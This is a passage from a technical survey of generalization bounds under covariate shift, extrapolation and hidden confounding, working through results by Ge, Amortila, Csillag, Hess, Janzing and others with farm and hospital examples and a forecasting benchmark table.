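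Across three datasets, the convolutional network WaveNet disagreed with its copy about ten times as much when the replacement came from another series, while transformers disagreed with theirs only slightly more than usual. Vankadara and colleagues suggest using the width of a model's 80% prediction interval as a warning sign because it needs no second model, but it is unreliable. On a collection of hourly series, WaveNet's interval widened from 1,254 to 3,445, but DeepAR's on Traffic widened only from 0.0282 to 0.0288 or 0.0294, which is within the variation between training runs.

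### When more data helps

A hypothesis class is well specified if it contains the true relationship between inputs and outcome. Its excess risk then comes only from estimation error, which shrinks to zero as the sample grows. The density ratio or condition number multiplies this error, so the gap goes to zero too. With hidden soil quality, by contrast, the gap stayed at 2.

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) prove a sharp version in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*. For many parametric classes, ordinary maximum likelihood on the training data has an excess risk after the shift of the order of

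Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n

The matrices I_S and I_T are the Fisher information under the old and new inputs, which measures how much one observation reveals about the parameters, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. No other method can improve on this by more than a constant factor, and the result holds even if D is infinite. For the farm with correlation 0.99, the trace is 2 if doses keep following the soil and 100.5 after the lottery. Standard formulas for least squares with normal inputs and noise of variance 1 give these averages:

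| Fields n | Excess risk if doses follow the soil | Excess risk after the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 103 | 0.020 | 1.005 |
| 1,003 | 0.002 | 0.101 |
| 10,003 | 0.0002 | 0.010 |

The farmer needs about 50 times as many fields to predict equally well after the lottery, but more records do solve the problem.

### What misspecification changes

If the model class does not contain the true function, the best predictor in the class depends on the input distribution. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) makes this point for linear models. Suppose the outcome is x² and the learner can fit only straight lines. With inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best line has a slope of 1 and an excess risk of 0.0056. If an intervention then sets all inputs between 0.9 and 1, the best line has a slope of 1.9, and the old line's excess risk rises to 0.015. More data from the original distribution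 does not help, because the line with slope 1 is the best one for that distribution.

Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024) show how bad this can get in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that some function in a finite class F is within a distance u of the truth at every input. Up to a constant, least squares then has an excess risk after the shift of at most

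D × u² + D × ln(|F|/α) / n

with probability 1 − α, where |F| is the number of functions in the class. The second term shrinks with n, but the first does not.

The first term reflects a real source of error, not an artefact of the proof. Suppose u = 0.05, D = 20, and the class contains two predictors. Predictor A is off by 0.05 everywhere, so its excess risk is 0.0025 on any inputs. Predictor B is exact on 95% of the training cases and off by slightly under 0.224 on the rest, so its excess risk in training is slightly under 0.0025. With unlimited data, least squares therefore chooses B. If the intervention moves every case into the region where B is wrong, B's excess risk is nearly 0.05, almost 20 times A's.

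Amortila and colleagues propose disagreement-based regression, which avoids this by comparing each pair of predictors only on the cases where their predictions differ by more than a threshold of at least 3u. In the example, a threshold of 0.15 leaves only the 5% of cases where B is wrong, so A wins. With unlimited data, the method's excess risk is at most a constant times u², whatever D is, and the learner doesn't need to know the new inputs in advance. A learner who does know them can weight each training case by its density ratio. Ge and colleagues prove that this weighting is optimal for some misspecified problems with a bounded ratio.

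### Inputs outside the training range

Neither weighting nor disagreement-based regression helps with inputs that never occurred in training. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2021) proves that nothing can be guaranteed for such inputs if the true function may be any continuous function, because two continuous functions can agree throughout the training range and differ by any amount outside it. So for any predictor and any number c, there is a system with the same observational distribution in which the predictor's worst-case risk exceeds the best achievable worst-case risk by at least c.

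A limit on how steep the function can be restores a guarantee. Suppose that its slope never exceeds K in size, and that every value set by an intervention lies within a distance δ of the training range. Suppose also that the learner already has the causal function exactly right inside that range, which unlimited data would allow when there is no hidden common cause. Moving from the nearest training point to the new input changes the true function by at most Kδ, and the learner's function by at most Kδ as well. The two can therefore differ by at most 2Kδ, and

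worst-case risk − lowest achievable worst-case risk ≤ 4δ²K²

Suppose the records cover doses up to 100 kg per hectare, and one more kilogram never changes the yield by more than 0.02 tonnes. For doses up to 110 kg, the prediction is off by at most 2 × 0.02 × 10 = 0.4 tonnes, so the bound on squared error is 0.16. For doses up to 150 kg, the prediction is off by at most 2 tonnes, so the bound is 4.

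The exact statement by Christiansen and colleagues also covers systems with hidden confounders, provided that the observational distribution determines the causal function inside the training range. The bound of 4δ²K² then holds if every intervention considered is confounding-removing, meaning that it makes the inputs independent of the hidden variables. If only some are, the bound increases by 4δK times the standard deviation of the part of the outcome that the inputs do not cause. If that standard deviation is 1 tonne, the bound for doses up to 110 kg rises from 0.16 to 0.96.

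Other assumptions about the function give very different guarantees. *Let Time Tell* (2026) compares how far apart two functions can be at a distance δ outside the training range if they agree inside it. The gap is zero for linear functions, at most 2Kδ for functions with slopes of at most K in magnitude, and unbounded for functions known only to be increasing. The limit K is an assumption about a region without data. Pfister and Bühlmann's method, described in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026), assumes that the function's derivatives are no larger outside the range than inside it. A learner can then estimate the limit from the training data, but those data cannot confirm that it holds outside the range.

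Ashok, Parmar and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy forecasts lose outside the training range, using *WhatIf-Bench*, a set of 37,665 forecasting tasks. The series come from simulators of data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks, with added effects of known size. Each history already contains interventions on the inputs, so the main difficulty is extrapolation. A "Replay" task repeats an earlier intervention, and a "Novel" task sets the inputs beyond the range in the history. Skill is the percentage reduction in error compared with repeating the last value.

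| Model | Skill on Replay tasks | Skill on Novel tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.8% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3% | 42.6% |
| TS-ICL (pretrained forecaster) | 80.4% | 23.6% |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 65.0% | 6.7% |
| Linear regression | 49.0% | −6.7% |

Linear regression does poorly on Novel tasks because many of the added effects are nonlinear. Each effect is monotonic, but that alone does not limit the error outside the observed range. Claude's skill on Novel tasks fell from 75% with one input set to 19% with five set at once, although the number of inputs made no clear difference on Replay tasks. Its skill on Novel tasks rose from 24% to 58% as the number of past interventions grew, but stayed well below its skill on Replay tasks.

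## How far can error rise when treatment was not assigned at random?

When doctors decide who gets a drug, the treated patients differ from the untreated ones, and the doctors' reasons may be missing from the records. A model fitted to the treated patients can then be badly wrong about everyone else. Its error on the whole population still has a limit that depends on how far the doctors' choices were from a coin flip.

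### One drug and two outcomes per patient

Suppose a hospital gave a drug to half of its pneumonia patients and now wants to predict how long any patient would stay in hospital if given the drug. Each patient has two potential outcomes: Y¹, the length of stay with the drug, and Y⁰, the length of stay without it. Let T be 1 for patients who received the drug and 0 for the others. The records show only Y¹ for the first group and only Y⁰ for the second.

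The propensity is the probability that a patient receives the treatment, given that patient's characteristics. In this hospital, half of the patients are under 65, and 70% of them received the drug, compared with 30% of the older half. The propensities given age are therefore 0.7 and 0.3. The overlap condition means that every propensity lies strictly between 0 and 1, so it holds here.

Let X stand for recorded characteristics, such as age, and U for unrecorded ones, such as frailty. Assume that X and U together include every common cause of treatment and outcome. The hospital fits a predictor f to the treated patients and can measure f's loss on them, E[L(Y, f(X)) | T = 1]. It needs the complete loss, E[L(Y¹, f(X))], which is an interventional risk: the expected loss if every patient received the drug and the mix of patients stayed the same.

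### From the treated patients to everyone

Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2024), in *Generalization Bounds for Causal Regression*, prove that for every λ > 0

complete loss ≤ loss on the treated + λΔ + σ²/(4λ)

Here σ² is the variance of the loss across all patients if everyone received the drug, and Δ measures how far the data are from a randomised trial. The derivation is short and uses only the covariance of two quantities.

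1. Let r = P(T=1|X, U) / P(T=1). By Bayes' rule, patients of a given kind are r times as common among the treated as in the whole hospital. In the example r is 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 for younger patients and 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 for older ones.
2. The loss on the treated is therefore the average of r × loss over all patients, and the complete loss exceeds it by the average of (1 − r) × loss.
3. Since r averages 1, that excess is the covariance between 1 − r and the loss. A covariance is at most the product of the two standard deviations, here √Δ and σ, where Δ = E[(r − 1)²].
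4. The product σ√Δ is at most λΔ + σ²/(4λ), with equality at λ = σ/(2√Δ).

In the example, Δ = ½ × 0.4² + ½ × 0.4² = 0.16. If the loss has variance 1, the best λ is 1.25, and the penalty is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. In a randomised trial every patient has the same propensity, so r is always 1, Δ is 0, and the penalty approaches 0 as λ grows.

The real gap can be as large as the penalty. Suppose the model's loss is 0 for every younger patient and 2 for every older one, which gives a variance of 1. The complete loss is 1 and the loss on the treated is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, so the gap is 0.4. The penalty would still be 0.4 if the 70–30 split had followed frailty and nobody had recorded it, because the derivation doesn't require the hospital to know which half each patient belongs to.

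λ matters when losses are large. With σ = 100 and the same Δ, the best λ gives a penalty of 40, while λ = 1 gives about 2,500. Csillag and colleagues point out that most earlier inequalities of this kind correspond to λ = 1.

To estimate the drug's effect, Y¹ − Y⁰, the hospital can fit one model to the treated patients and another to the untreated, then subtract the second model's predictions from the first's. The squared error of the difference is at most twice the sum of the two models' complete losses. With a loss variance of 1 in both groups, each model has a penalty of 0.4, so the bound is twice the sum of the observed losses plus 1.6. For absolute error, the bound doesn't need the factor of two.

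### What reweighting removes

The hospital knows the patients' ages, so it can correct for the age difference. It multiplies each treated patient's loss by w(X) = P(T=1) / P(T=1|X), which is 0.71 for younger patients and 1.67 for older ones. The treated group then has the age mix of the whole hospital, and Δ becomes

Δ = E[ ( P(T=1|X, U) / P(T=1|X) − 1 )² ]

This is zero when there is no hidden confounder, and the problem is then covariate shift with a known density ratio. Otherwise it measures how much knowing the hidden characteristics would improve a prediction of who gets the drug.

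Suppose half of each age group is frail. Doctors give the drug to 80% of frail younger patients and 60% of other younger patients, and to 40% of frail older patients and 20% of other older patients. The propensities given age are still 0.7 for younger patients and 0.3 for older patients. With a loss variance of 1 and no weights, Δ is 0.2 and the penalty is 0.45. Weights reduce Δ to 0.066 and the penalty to 0.26, but no weighting by age can remove the rest.

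### Estimating the distance from a trial

The hospital can't compute Δ, because it depends on U. Csillag and colleagues therefore bound it with a model ν(X) that predicts from the recorded characteristics who received the drug:

Δ ≤ 2 E[ (w(X)/p)² (ν(X) − T)² ] + 2 E[ (w(X) T/p − 1)² ]

where p is the treated share. With equal weights, the first average is ν's Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted probability and what happened, divided by p². The inequality survives hidden confounding because the true propensity given X and U has the lowest possible score, so any model ν(X) scores at least as high.

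However, the right-hand side never reaches zero in a real study, because it compares the yes-or-no assignments, rather than the propensities, with perfect balance. It therefore counts the randomness of a coin flip as a departure from a trial. The table applies the formula with equal weights to three studies that each treat half of the patients.

| Study | True Δ | Second average alone | Full bound on Δ |
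|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Propensities of 0.7 and 0.3, no hidden confounder | 0.16 | 1 | 3.68 |
| Same recorded propensities, but a hidden factor decides every treatment | 1 | 1 | 3.68 |

The bound is largest for the trial, where nobody can predict the treatment. It is the same for the second and third studies, although only the third has hidden confounding. So the bound holds for any hidden confounder but doesn't measure how strong the confounder is. It also holds without the Brier term, because the second average alone is at least Δ. Squaring the gap for random assignments gives, on average, at least as much as squaring the gap for their probabilities. With equal weights, this simpler bound is (1 − p)/p, which depends only on the proportion of patients who received the drug.

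For a loss between 0 and M, σ is at most M/2. If σ equals M/2 and the model's loss on the treated half is 0.2M, the full bound for the trial is 1.2M, which is useless because no loss exceeds M. The simpler limit gives 0.7M. Assuming the worst possible loss for every untreated patient gives 0.6M without any theory. The empirical bound can be lower than 0.6M only if we know that σ is much smaller than M/2, and we can't learn this from the records of treated patients.

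### The finite-sample bound

Csillag and colleagues combine these pieces into a guarantee that holds with probability at least 1 − δ for all predictors in one class and all propensity models in another. If n₁ of the n patients received the drug, the complete loss is at most the sum of the following terms.

| Term | What it accounts for | With more data |
|---|---|---|
| Average weighted loss on the n₁ treated patients | Training error | Approaches its population value |
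| λ × the estimated bound on Δ | Distance from a trial | Stays positive |
| M²/(16λ) | Variance of the loss, at its largest possible value | Stays the same |
| 2 × Rademacher complexity of the weighted predictor class | Choosing f after seeing the data | Shrinks |
| 2 × Rademacher complexity of the propensity models | Choosing ν after seeing the data | Shrinks |
| (M·w_max + C√(n₁/n)) × √(ln(2/δ)/(2n₁)) | Chance variation, including rare patients with large weights | Shrinks |

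The constant C is 2λ[(w_max/p)² + max{1, (w_max/p − 1)²}], where w_max is the largest weight. (The printed corollary multiplies the estimate of Δ by λ twice and leaves the factor 2λ out of C.) Class capacity therefore affects only the terms that shrink with more records, so using a simpler predictor class does not change the second and third terms.

The largest weight, w_max, comes from the patients who were least likely to get the drug. If 1 in 100 patients of some kind received it and half of all patients were treated, the weight is 50. Csillag and colleagues observe that more data eventually offsets the effect of a large weight, but this can take a lot of data because C grows with the square of w_max. For a fixed λ, if w_max doubles, keeping the part of the last term that depends on C constant takes about 16 times as many patients.

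### How tight the bound was in simulations

Earlier bounds of this type use learned representations. Shalit, Johansson and Sontag (2017) developed neural networks for estimating individual treatment effects, with generalisation bounds that add the observed loss to a distance between the treated and untreated groups in the network's internal representation of patients. A later version by Johansson and colleagues (2022) covers mean squared error and measures capacity by the pseudo-dimension, an analogue of the VC dimension for numerical predictions.

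Csillag and colleagues compared their bound with the 2022 bound on three simulated datasets, fitting random forests to training samples of different sizes. A simulation contains every patient's Y¹ and Y⁰, so the complete loss is known.

- The first dataset imitates a randomised trial of a programme for infants, with covariates and outcomes drawn from models fitted to the trial.
- The second comes from a 2016 causal inference competition and has recorded confounders only.
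- The third alters the second by subtracting 20 from Y¹ for every untreated patient, so the treatment itself becomes the hidden confounder and overlap fails.

With the true Δ, the bound almost matched the complete loss on the first and third datasets and was within the same order of magnitude on the second. The Brier score version was looser but still close on the third. The 2022 bound was several orders of magnitude looser on all three. On the third dataset, the new bound was more than 30 times tighter with the best λ than with some other values.

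The third dataset is hard for a model but favors a tight bound. If the forest fits the treated patients well, its squared error is small for them and around 400 for the untreated, so the loss rises and falls almost exactly with the propensity. In that case, the covariance in the derivation equals the product of the standard deviations. The bound's close match here is therefore weak evidence of how tight it would be on data in which loss and propensity are only loosely related.

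They also used the bound to choose between models that estimated the effect of sex on the progression of Parkinson's disease from patients' voice recordings and a few other features. Two random-forest methods had clearly the lowest observed loss. With the bound's penalty included, they were about level with gradient boosting, and all three still beat linear models. The penalty was based on an assumed loss variance of at most 10⁻⁵, well above the 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁸ in the observed data. However, an effect like the one built into the third simulated dataset would break that assumption, and the observed data would look the same.

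### What the records alone allow

A bound on a model's loss depends on how far the interventional outcomes can be from the observed ones, and several methods bound that difference directly. *Information-Theoretic Causal Bounds under Unmeasured Confounding* (Jung and Kang, 2026) bounds it using only the propensity e, the probability of treatment given the recorded characteristics. Among patients with the same characteristics, a share e is treated. If all of them were treated, the outcome distribution would combine the known outcomes of that share, with weight e, and the unknown outcomes of the rest, with weight 1 − e. The total variation distance between observed and interventional outcomes, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event, is therefore at most 1 − e. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of distance between distributions, is at most −ln e. These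 limits are 0.3 and 0.36 for the hospital's younger patients, and 0.7 and 1.20 for its older patients.

Jung and Kang convert the limits into intervals for the average outcome. In their formulas, the unknown part can lie anywhere in the range of outcomes seen among the treated, so the interval is unlimited if that range is, although they present the intervals as requiring no assumption that outcomes are bounded. If the outcome is a score from 0 to 100 and treated patients cover the whole range, the interval spans at least 30 points for younger patients and 70 for older ones. In their simulations with heavy-tailed outcomes, the intervals were finite and contained the true effect, but that finite width has to come from the finite sample and the constraints on the fitted networks. The intervals also contained the true effect on the infant data when 20 of the 25 covariates were hidden.

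If half of the patients took a drug and 80% of them recovered, then the share of all patients who would recover with the drug lies between 40%, if none of the untreated would, and 90%, if all of them would. For yes-or-no outcomes like this one, the range is as wide as the untreated share of patients, and a larger sample does not narrow it.

*A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions* (2026) narrows the interval by assuming that hidden confounding affects at most a share θ of the population. The interval is exactly 80% when θ = 0 and 40% to 90% when θ = 1. When θ = 0.1, the paper's formulas give 72% to 90%.

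### Assuming a limit on hidden confounding

Sensitivity analysis goes back to Cornfield and colleagues in 1959. *A sensitivity analysis for the average derivative effect* (2025) describes an analyst who accepts that hidden confounding exists and asks how strong it would have to be to overturn a conclusion. The most common version today is the marginal sensitivity model, which Zhiqiang Tan proposed in 2006. It assumes that the odds of treatment given X and U differ from the odds given X alone by a factor of at most Γ in either direction. Γ = 1 means no hidden confounding.

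*Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) uses the sharp bounds for this model, which are the narrowest bounds valid for a given Γ. The table uses the paper's formulas with a recorded propensity of one half and normally distributed outcomes, and gives margins in standard deviations of the outcome.

| Γ | Possible true propensity | Margin for the average outcome under treatment | Margin for the treatment effect |
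|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.33 to 0.67 | ±0.27 | ±0.55 |
| 5 | 0.17 to 0.83 | ±0.60 | ±1.20 |
| 10 | 0.09 to 0.91 | ±0.81 | ±1.62 |

At Γ = 2, an estimated effect of half a standard deviation is already compatible with no effect. The margins would remain even with unlimited data, and sampling error adds to them.

Γ also gives an upper bound on Δ, which the Brier score couldn't. If the recorded propensity is 1/2 and Γ = 2, the true propensity differs from it by at most 1/6, a third of the recorded value. After reweighting, Δ is therefore at most 1/9, and a model's complete loss exceeds its weighted loss on the treated by at most σ/3.

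An instrument can narrow the interval. It is a variable that influences treatment, affects the outcome only through treatment and shares no hidden cause with the outcome. *Sharp Instrumental Variable Bounds under The Marginal Sensitivity Model* (2026) combines an instrument with a limit Γ and applies the method to the effect of Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, on emergency-department visits in Oregon. *A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2025) covers a method that widens prediction intervals for single patients to allow for the worst confounding under a chosen Γ. *Robust Sensitivity Analysis via Augmented Percentile Bootstrap under Simultaneous Violations of Unconfoundedness* (2025) offers confidence bounds for cases where overlap fails too, but the analyst has to choose a second parameter. *Amortizing Causal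 Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks* (2026) saves computing time by training a network that returns the bounds for a new dataset in a single pass, though the analyst must still supply the sensitivity level.

### Choosing treatments under a limit

A hospital that uses its records to decide whom to treat can choose the policy with the best worst case under Γ. Hess and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy π in a class Π has

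average outcome under π ≤ estimated worst case + 2C_v [ R_n(Π) + (5/2)√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) ]

where lower outcomes are better, R_n(Π) is the Rademacher complexity of the policy class, and C_v = 2C_y(1 + 1/Γ + Γ) for outcomes of size at most C_y. Capacity again affects only the part that shrinks with n. That part is 3.7 times as large at Γ = 10 as at Γ = 1, so allowing for more confounding also takes more data. The cost of the confounding itself is inside the estimated worst case and doesn't shrink. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, derive similar worst-case criteria and show how the regret of the learned policy behaves in large samples.

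In simulations with a known Γ, Hess and colleagues compared their method with an earlier robust method by Kallus and Zhou and with two standard methods that ignore hidden confounding. The table gives the average improvement in outcome over random treatment, so higher numbers are better.

| True Γ | Inverse propensity weighting | Doubly robust | Kallus and Zhou | Hess and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
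| 2 | 1.31 | 1.30 | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| 6 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

The standard methods did slightly better than the robust ones under mild confounding, because guarding against a worst case that doesn't occur reduces performance. The standard methods were barely better than random treatment when confounding was strong. Both robust methods received the correct Γ in these runs, which no hospital would have.

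Ek and Zachariah (2025), in *Learning Treatment Allocations with Risk Control Under Partial Identifiability*, control a different quantity, the treatment risk, which is the share of treated patients who get no benefit. Their method picks a policy that keeps this risk below a tolerance τ with a chosen probability. The guarantee holds for finite samples and any confounding up to Γ. The method replaces each treated patient's weight with the largest that Γ allows. At a propensity of one half, the weight rises from 2 to 3 for Γ = 2, so a measured risk of 30% becomes a worst case of 45%. For Γ = 5, the weight rises to 6 and the worst case to 90%.

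In 1,000 simulated datasets of 2,000 patients each, a hidden variable changed the odds of treatment by a factor of 2. Policies learned under Γ = 2 kept the risk below the tolerance, as guaranteed. Policies learned from the same data with the same method under Γ = 1 did not. However, more patients in the population failed to recover under the Γ = 2 policies.

### Where the limit comes from

Analysts can't determine Γ from the records, so they look for a plausible value. They often leave out a recorded characteristic, as if it were hidden, and measure how much the treatment odds change. Ek and Zachariah did this for 4,218 pupils in a Tennessee study of class size and got values of 1.5 to 1.7 for the two most influential characteristics. That range is credible only if no unrecorded characteristic affects the treatment odds more than those two do.

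A test on stroke patients suggests that the Γ that works best may be far from the strength of the confounding in the data. Hess and colleagues took a randomised trial of aspirin and heparin and deleted 60% of the untreated patients with above-average blood pressure and 60% of the aspirin patients with below-average blood pressure. They then removed blood pressure from the data. The deletions changed the odds of aspirin against no treatment by a factor of 2.5 in each blood-pressure group, but their method found its best policy at Γ = 24. They could tell which Γ worked best only because the original trial gave them the true value of each policy.

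*The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data* (2025) proves theoretical limits on how well even an experiment can measure the hidden confounding in an observational study.

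## Can a restricted hypothesis class limit the damage from hidden confounding?

A restricted class can limit the damage from hidden confounding if the confounder's effect on the outcome is unrelated to its effect on the inputs. The penalties for non-random treatment didn't shrink when the hospital used a simpler model, because they allowed for the worst confounder of a given strength. In *Causal Regularization*, Janzing assumes instead that the confounder acts on the outcome in a random direction. A small class is then unlikely to contain functions that fit much of the confounding.

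### The size of the gap

Janzing's model splits the outcome into two parts:

Y = Y′ + Zc

Y′ comes from the inputs X and from noise unrelated to the confounder. Z is a list of ℓ uncorrelated hidden causes, each with mean 0 and variance 1 (rescaling can bring any set of causes into this form). The list c holds their weights, so the hidden causes add Zc = c₁Z₁ + … + c_ℓZ_ℓ to the outcome. This sum has variance V = c₁² + … + c_ℓ². The hidden causes may influence the inputs in any way. In the original farm example, soil quality is the only hidden cause, and its weight is 1.

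Let g(x) be the average of Y′ at x. It is also the average outcome when somebody sets the inputs to x, so g is the best predictor under intervention. Any other predictor f makes the mistake

Y − f(X) = [Y′ − g(X)] + [g(X) − f(X)] + Zc

The risk under squared loss is the average square of this sum. The squares of the three terms have the same averages with and without an intervention. The products involving the first bracket average to zero, because that bracket is pure noise at every x. What remains is 2[g(X) − f(X)]Zc. It averages to zero when an intervention makes X independent of Z, but not in the observational data. Therefore

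R_int(f) − R_obs(f) = 2 Cov(f(X) − g(X), Zc)

Janzing's published lemma has the same formula without the factor of 2. On the original farm, f(x) = 2x and g(x) = x, so the covariance of x with soil quality is 1. The formula with the factor gives a gap of 2, which matches the risks of 1 and 3 found earlier, while the published lemma gives 1. The proof in the supplement loses the factor because its expansion of the square includes each cross term once instead of twice.

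A reviewer for NeurIPS 2019, which accepted the paper, reported no problems in the proofs. But later work supports the factor of 2. It appears in the corresponding lemma of *Causal Forecasting*, which Janzing co-wrote. It also follows from subtracting the exact risks that Vankadara and colleagues derive for linear predictors in *Interpolation and Regularization for Causal Learning*.

### Correlation dimension and the bound

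Each function f in a class F has a covariance with each of the hidden causes Z₁ to Z_ℓ, and these ℓ covariances form a point in ℓ-dimensional space. The correlation dimension of F (d_corr) is the dimension of the smallest subspace that contains the points for every f in F. It is the number of independent directions in which functions in F can correlate with the hidden causes.

For linear functions of nine inputs, the correlation dimension d_corr is at most 9. More generally, it can't exceed the number of functions whose weighted sums generate the class. The confounder can also limit d_corr. If the hidden causes are independent and only nine of them influence the inputs, then no function of the inputs correlates with the other causes, so d_corr is at most 9 even for a huge neural network.

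Suppose that f(X) − g(X) has a standard deviation of at most b for every f in F, and let k = d_corr + 1. Janzing's theorem, with the missing factor restored, is that for any β > 1, all f in F satisfy

R_int(f) ≤ R_obs(f) + 2b√(Vβk/ℓ)

with probability at least 1 − e^(k(1 − β + ln β)/2), if nature draws c at random from all directions with the same V. The proof has four steps.

1. Write v for the list of covariances between f(X) − g(X) and the ℓ hidden causes. The gap is then 2 v·c.
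2. The list v has length at most b, because the hidden causes are uncorrelated and have variance 1.
3. All these lists, for every f in F, lie in one subspace of dimension at most k. (The class accounts for d_corr dimensions, and g may add one.) Only the component of c inside this subspace affects the gap, so the gap is at most 2b times that component's length.
4. A randomly oriented c has on average a share k/ℓ of its squared length in the subspace. By a standard result on random projections, the share exceeds βk/ℓ with probability at most e^(k(1 − β + ln β)/2).

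A random vector in a high-dimensional space is therefore nearly perpendicular to any low-dimensional subspace fixed in advance. This holds for the whole subspace at once, so it applies to every function in the class, including the one that fits the data best.

The theorem has n where the exponent above has k, and does not define n. Elsewhere in the paper n is the sample size, but in the proof it is the dimension of the subspace. The preprint also gives the probability that the bound holds as e^(…), which the conference version corrects to 1 − e^(…).

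For V = b = 1, β = 4 and d_corr = 9, the bound holds with probability 99.97%. It has these values:

| Hidden causes ℓ | Published bound on the gap | Corrected bound |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| 40 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 1.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 100,000 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

A covariance can't exceed the product of two standard deviations, so the gap is at most 2b√V, which is 2 in this example. The theorem improves on this bound only when ℓ is greater than βk, which is 40 here.

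The missing factor makes the published theorem false in some cases, including one that Janzing uses as an illustration. Suppose there are 1,000 inputs, each equal to one hidden cause, and F contains linear functions of all of them. If the causal slopes are a, the best observational predictor has slopes a + c, and its gap is exactly 2V. But with β = 2 and b = √V, the published bound, which is supposed to hold with near certainty, is only about 1.41V.

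### How it differs from a statistical bound

The probability in a statistical bound is over the draw of the training sample, but in Janzing's bound it is over the draw of c, which determines how the hidden causes affect the outcome and is drawn only once per system. A farmer with an unlucky c will have the same c next year, so a second set of records from the same farm will be just as misleading. The 99.97% is how often the bound would hold across many systems with independent draws of c.

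Janzing's set-up contains confounding, though one reviewer thought it might not because c is zero on average. That average is over systems, but each system has one particular c, whose effect does not average out over records.

Khanzadeh and colleagues' observational floor applies to the worst candidate system, whereas Janzing's theorem is about how rarely a random draw of c produces a bad system.

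The two kinds of bound add up. If each fails with probability at most 1%, then with probability at least 98%

R_int(f) ≤ training error + C(F, n) + 2b√(Vβk/ℓ)

The size of the training sample appears only in C(F, n), and the number of hidden causes only in the last term. For an example, take nine inputs, each equal to one of ℓ normally distributed hidden causes, with V = 1 and no other noise. Standard formulas for least squares give these averages over samples and over draws of c:

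| Hidden causes ℓ | Records n | Training error | Sampling gap | Causal gap | Interventional risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 110 | 0.910 | 0.170 | 0.018 | 1.098 |
| 1,000 | 10,010 | 0.990 | 0.002 | 0.018 | 1.010 |
| 20 | 110 | 0.505 | 0.095 | 0.900 | 1.500 |
| 20 | 10,010 | 0.550 | 0.001 | 0.900 | 1.450 |

The lowest achievable interventional risk is 1. With 1,000 hidden causes, the predictor has a risk close to this, even though those causes add a variance of 1 to the outcome. Their combined effect is too complicated for a linear function of nine inputs to fit, so the regression treats nearly all of it as noise. With 20 hidden causes, the nine inputs capture almost half of the confounding. This second system does much worse under intervention, even though its test error is much lower (0.55 versus 0.99).

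### What a smaller class gains

A small causal gap means only that the interventional risk is close to the observational risk, and both can be high. Return to the system with 1,000 recorded inputs, each equal to one of 1,000 hidden causes, and let V = 1. Suppose that only nine of the inputs affect the outcome, with slopes whose squares add up to 1. With unlimited data, the best observational predictor in each class has these average risks:

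| Class | Correlation dimension | Observational risk | Interventional risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear in all 1,000 inputs | 1,000 | 0 | 2 |
| Linear in the nine inputs that matter | 9 | 0.991 | 1.009 |
| Linear in nine other inputs | 9 | 1.991 | 2.009 |
| Always guess the average | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The full class fits the records perfectly, but under intervention it does no better than guessing the average. Its correlation dimension equals ℓ, so it can fit every part of c, and the theorem does not limit the damage from confounding. Restricting the class to the right nine inputs halves the interventional risk, although the restricted class would do much worse than the full class on held-out records. A class restricted to the wrong nine inputs has the same correlation dimension and the same small gap of 0.018 between observational and interventional risk, but its predictor is useless because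 it leaves out the real effects.

The restriction therefore has to come from knowledge of which inputs matter, as it did for the colour-blind digit classifier. In Janzing's bound, this knowledge enters through b. The two one-member classes from the original farm, x and 2x, both have a correlation dimension of 1, but b is 0 for x and 1 for 2x. Computing b requires knowing the causal function g.

The same reviewer found it paradoxical that confounding is so damaging when the inputs equal the hidden causes, since every confounder is then effectively recorded. The problem is a lack of overlap, which the original farmer would face even with soil records.

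### Independent causal mechanisms

The random draw of c is a strong version of an assumption called independent causal mechanisms, which holds that the processes that make up a system carry no information about one another. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) points out that "independent" does not mean statistical independence between variables. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* notes that many variables in a causal graph can depend on each other even if all the mechanisms are independent. On a farm, soil, dose and yield may be strongly correlated, but under the assumption, someone who learned how soil properties determine the doses would learn nothing about how those properties directly affect the yield.

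Janzing and Schölkopf (2017), in *Detecting confounding in multivariate linear models via spectral analysis*, describe a formal version based on description length, in which knowing one mechanism should not allow a shorter description of another. Because the shortest description is uncomputable, they use a geometric version for linear models with many inputs. If the causal slopes arise independently of how the inputs vary, they are unlikely to line up with the direction in which the inputs vary most or least.

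Janzing's bound requires more than the absence of shared information. Every direction of c must be equally likely, so that the confounding spreads over many hidden causes, and the hidden causes must far outnumber the directions the class can reach. *Interpolation and Regularization for Causal Learning* drops the second condition and requires only at least as many hidden causes as inputs. If c has a random direction in its model, the average causal gap of the best observational predictor works out to 2Vd/ℓ, where d is the number of inputs and ℓ the number of hidden causes, so the gap is small only if the hidden causes far outnumber the inputs. The paper's version of independent mechanisms gives random directions to the causal and confounding parts of the fitted slopes, which ensures only that the two parts are nearly perpendicular when there are many inputs. Without that assumption, the confounder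 may hide half of an effect or reverse its sign.

### Cases that break the assumption

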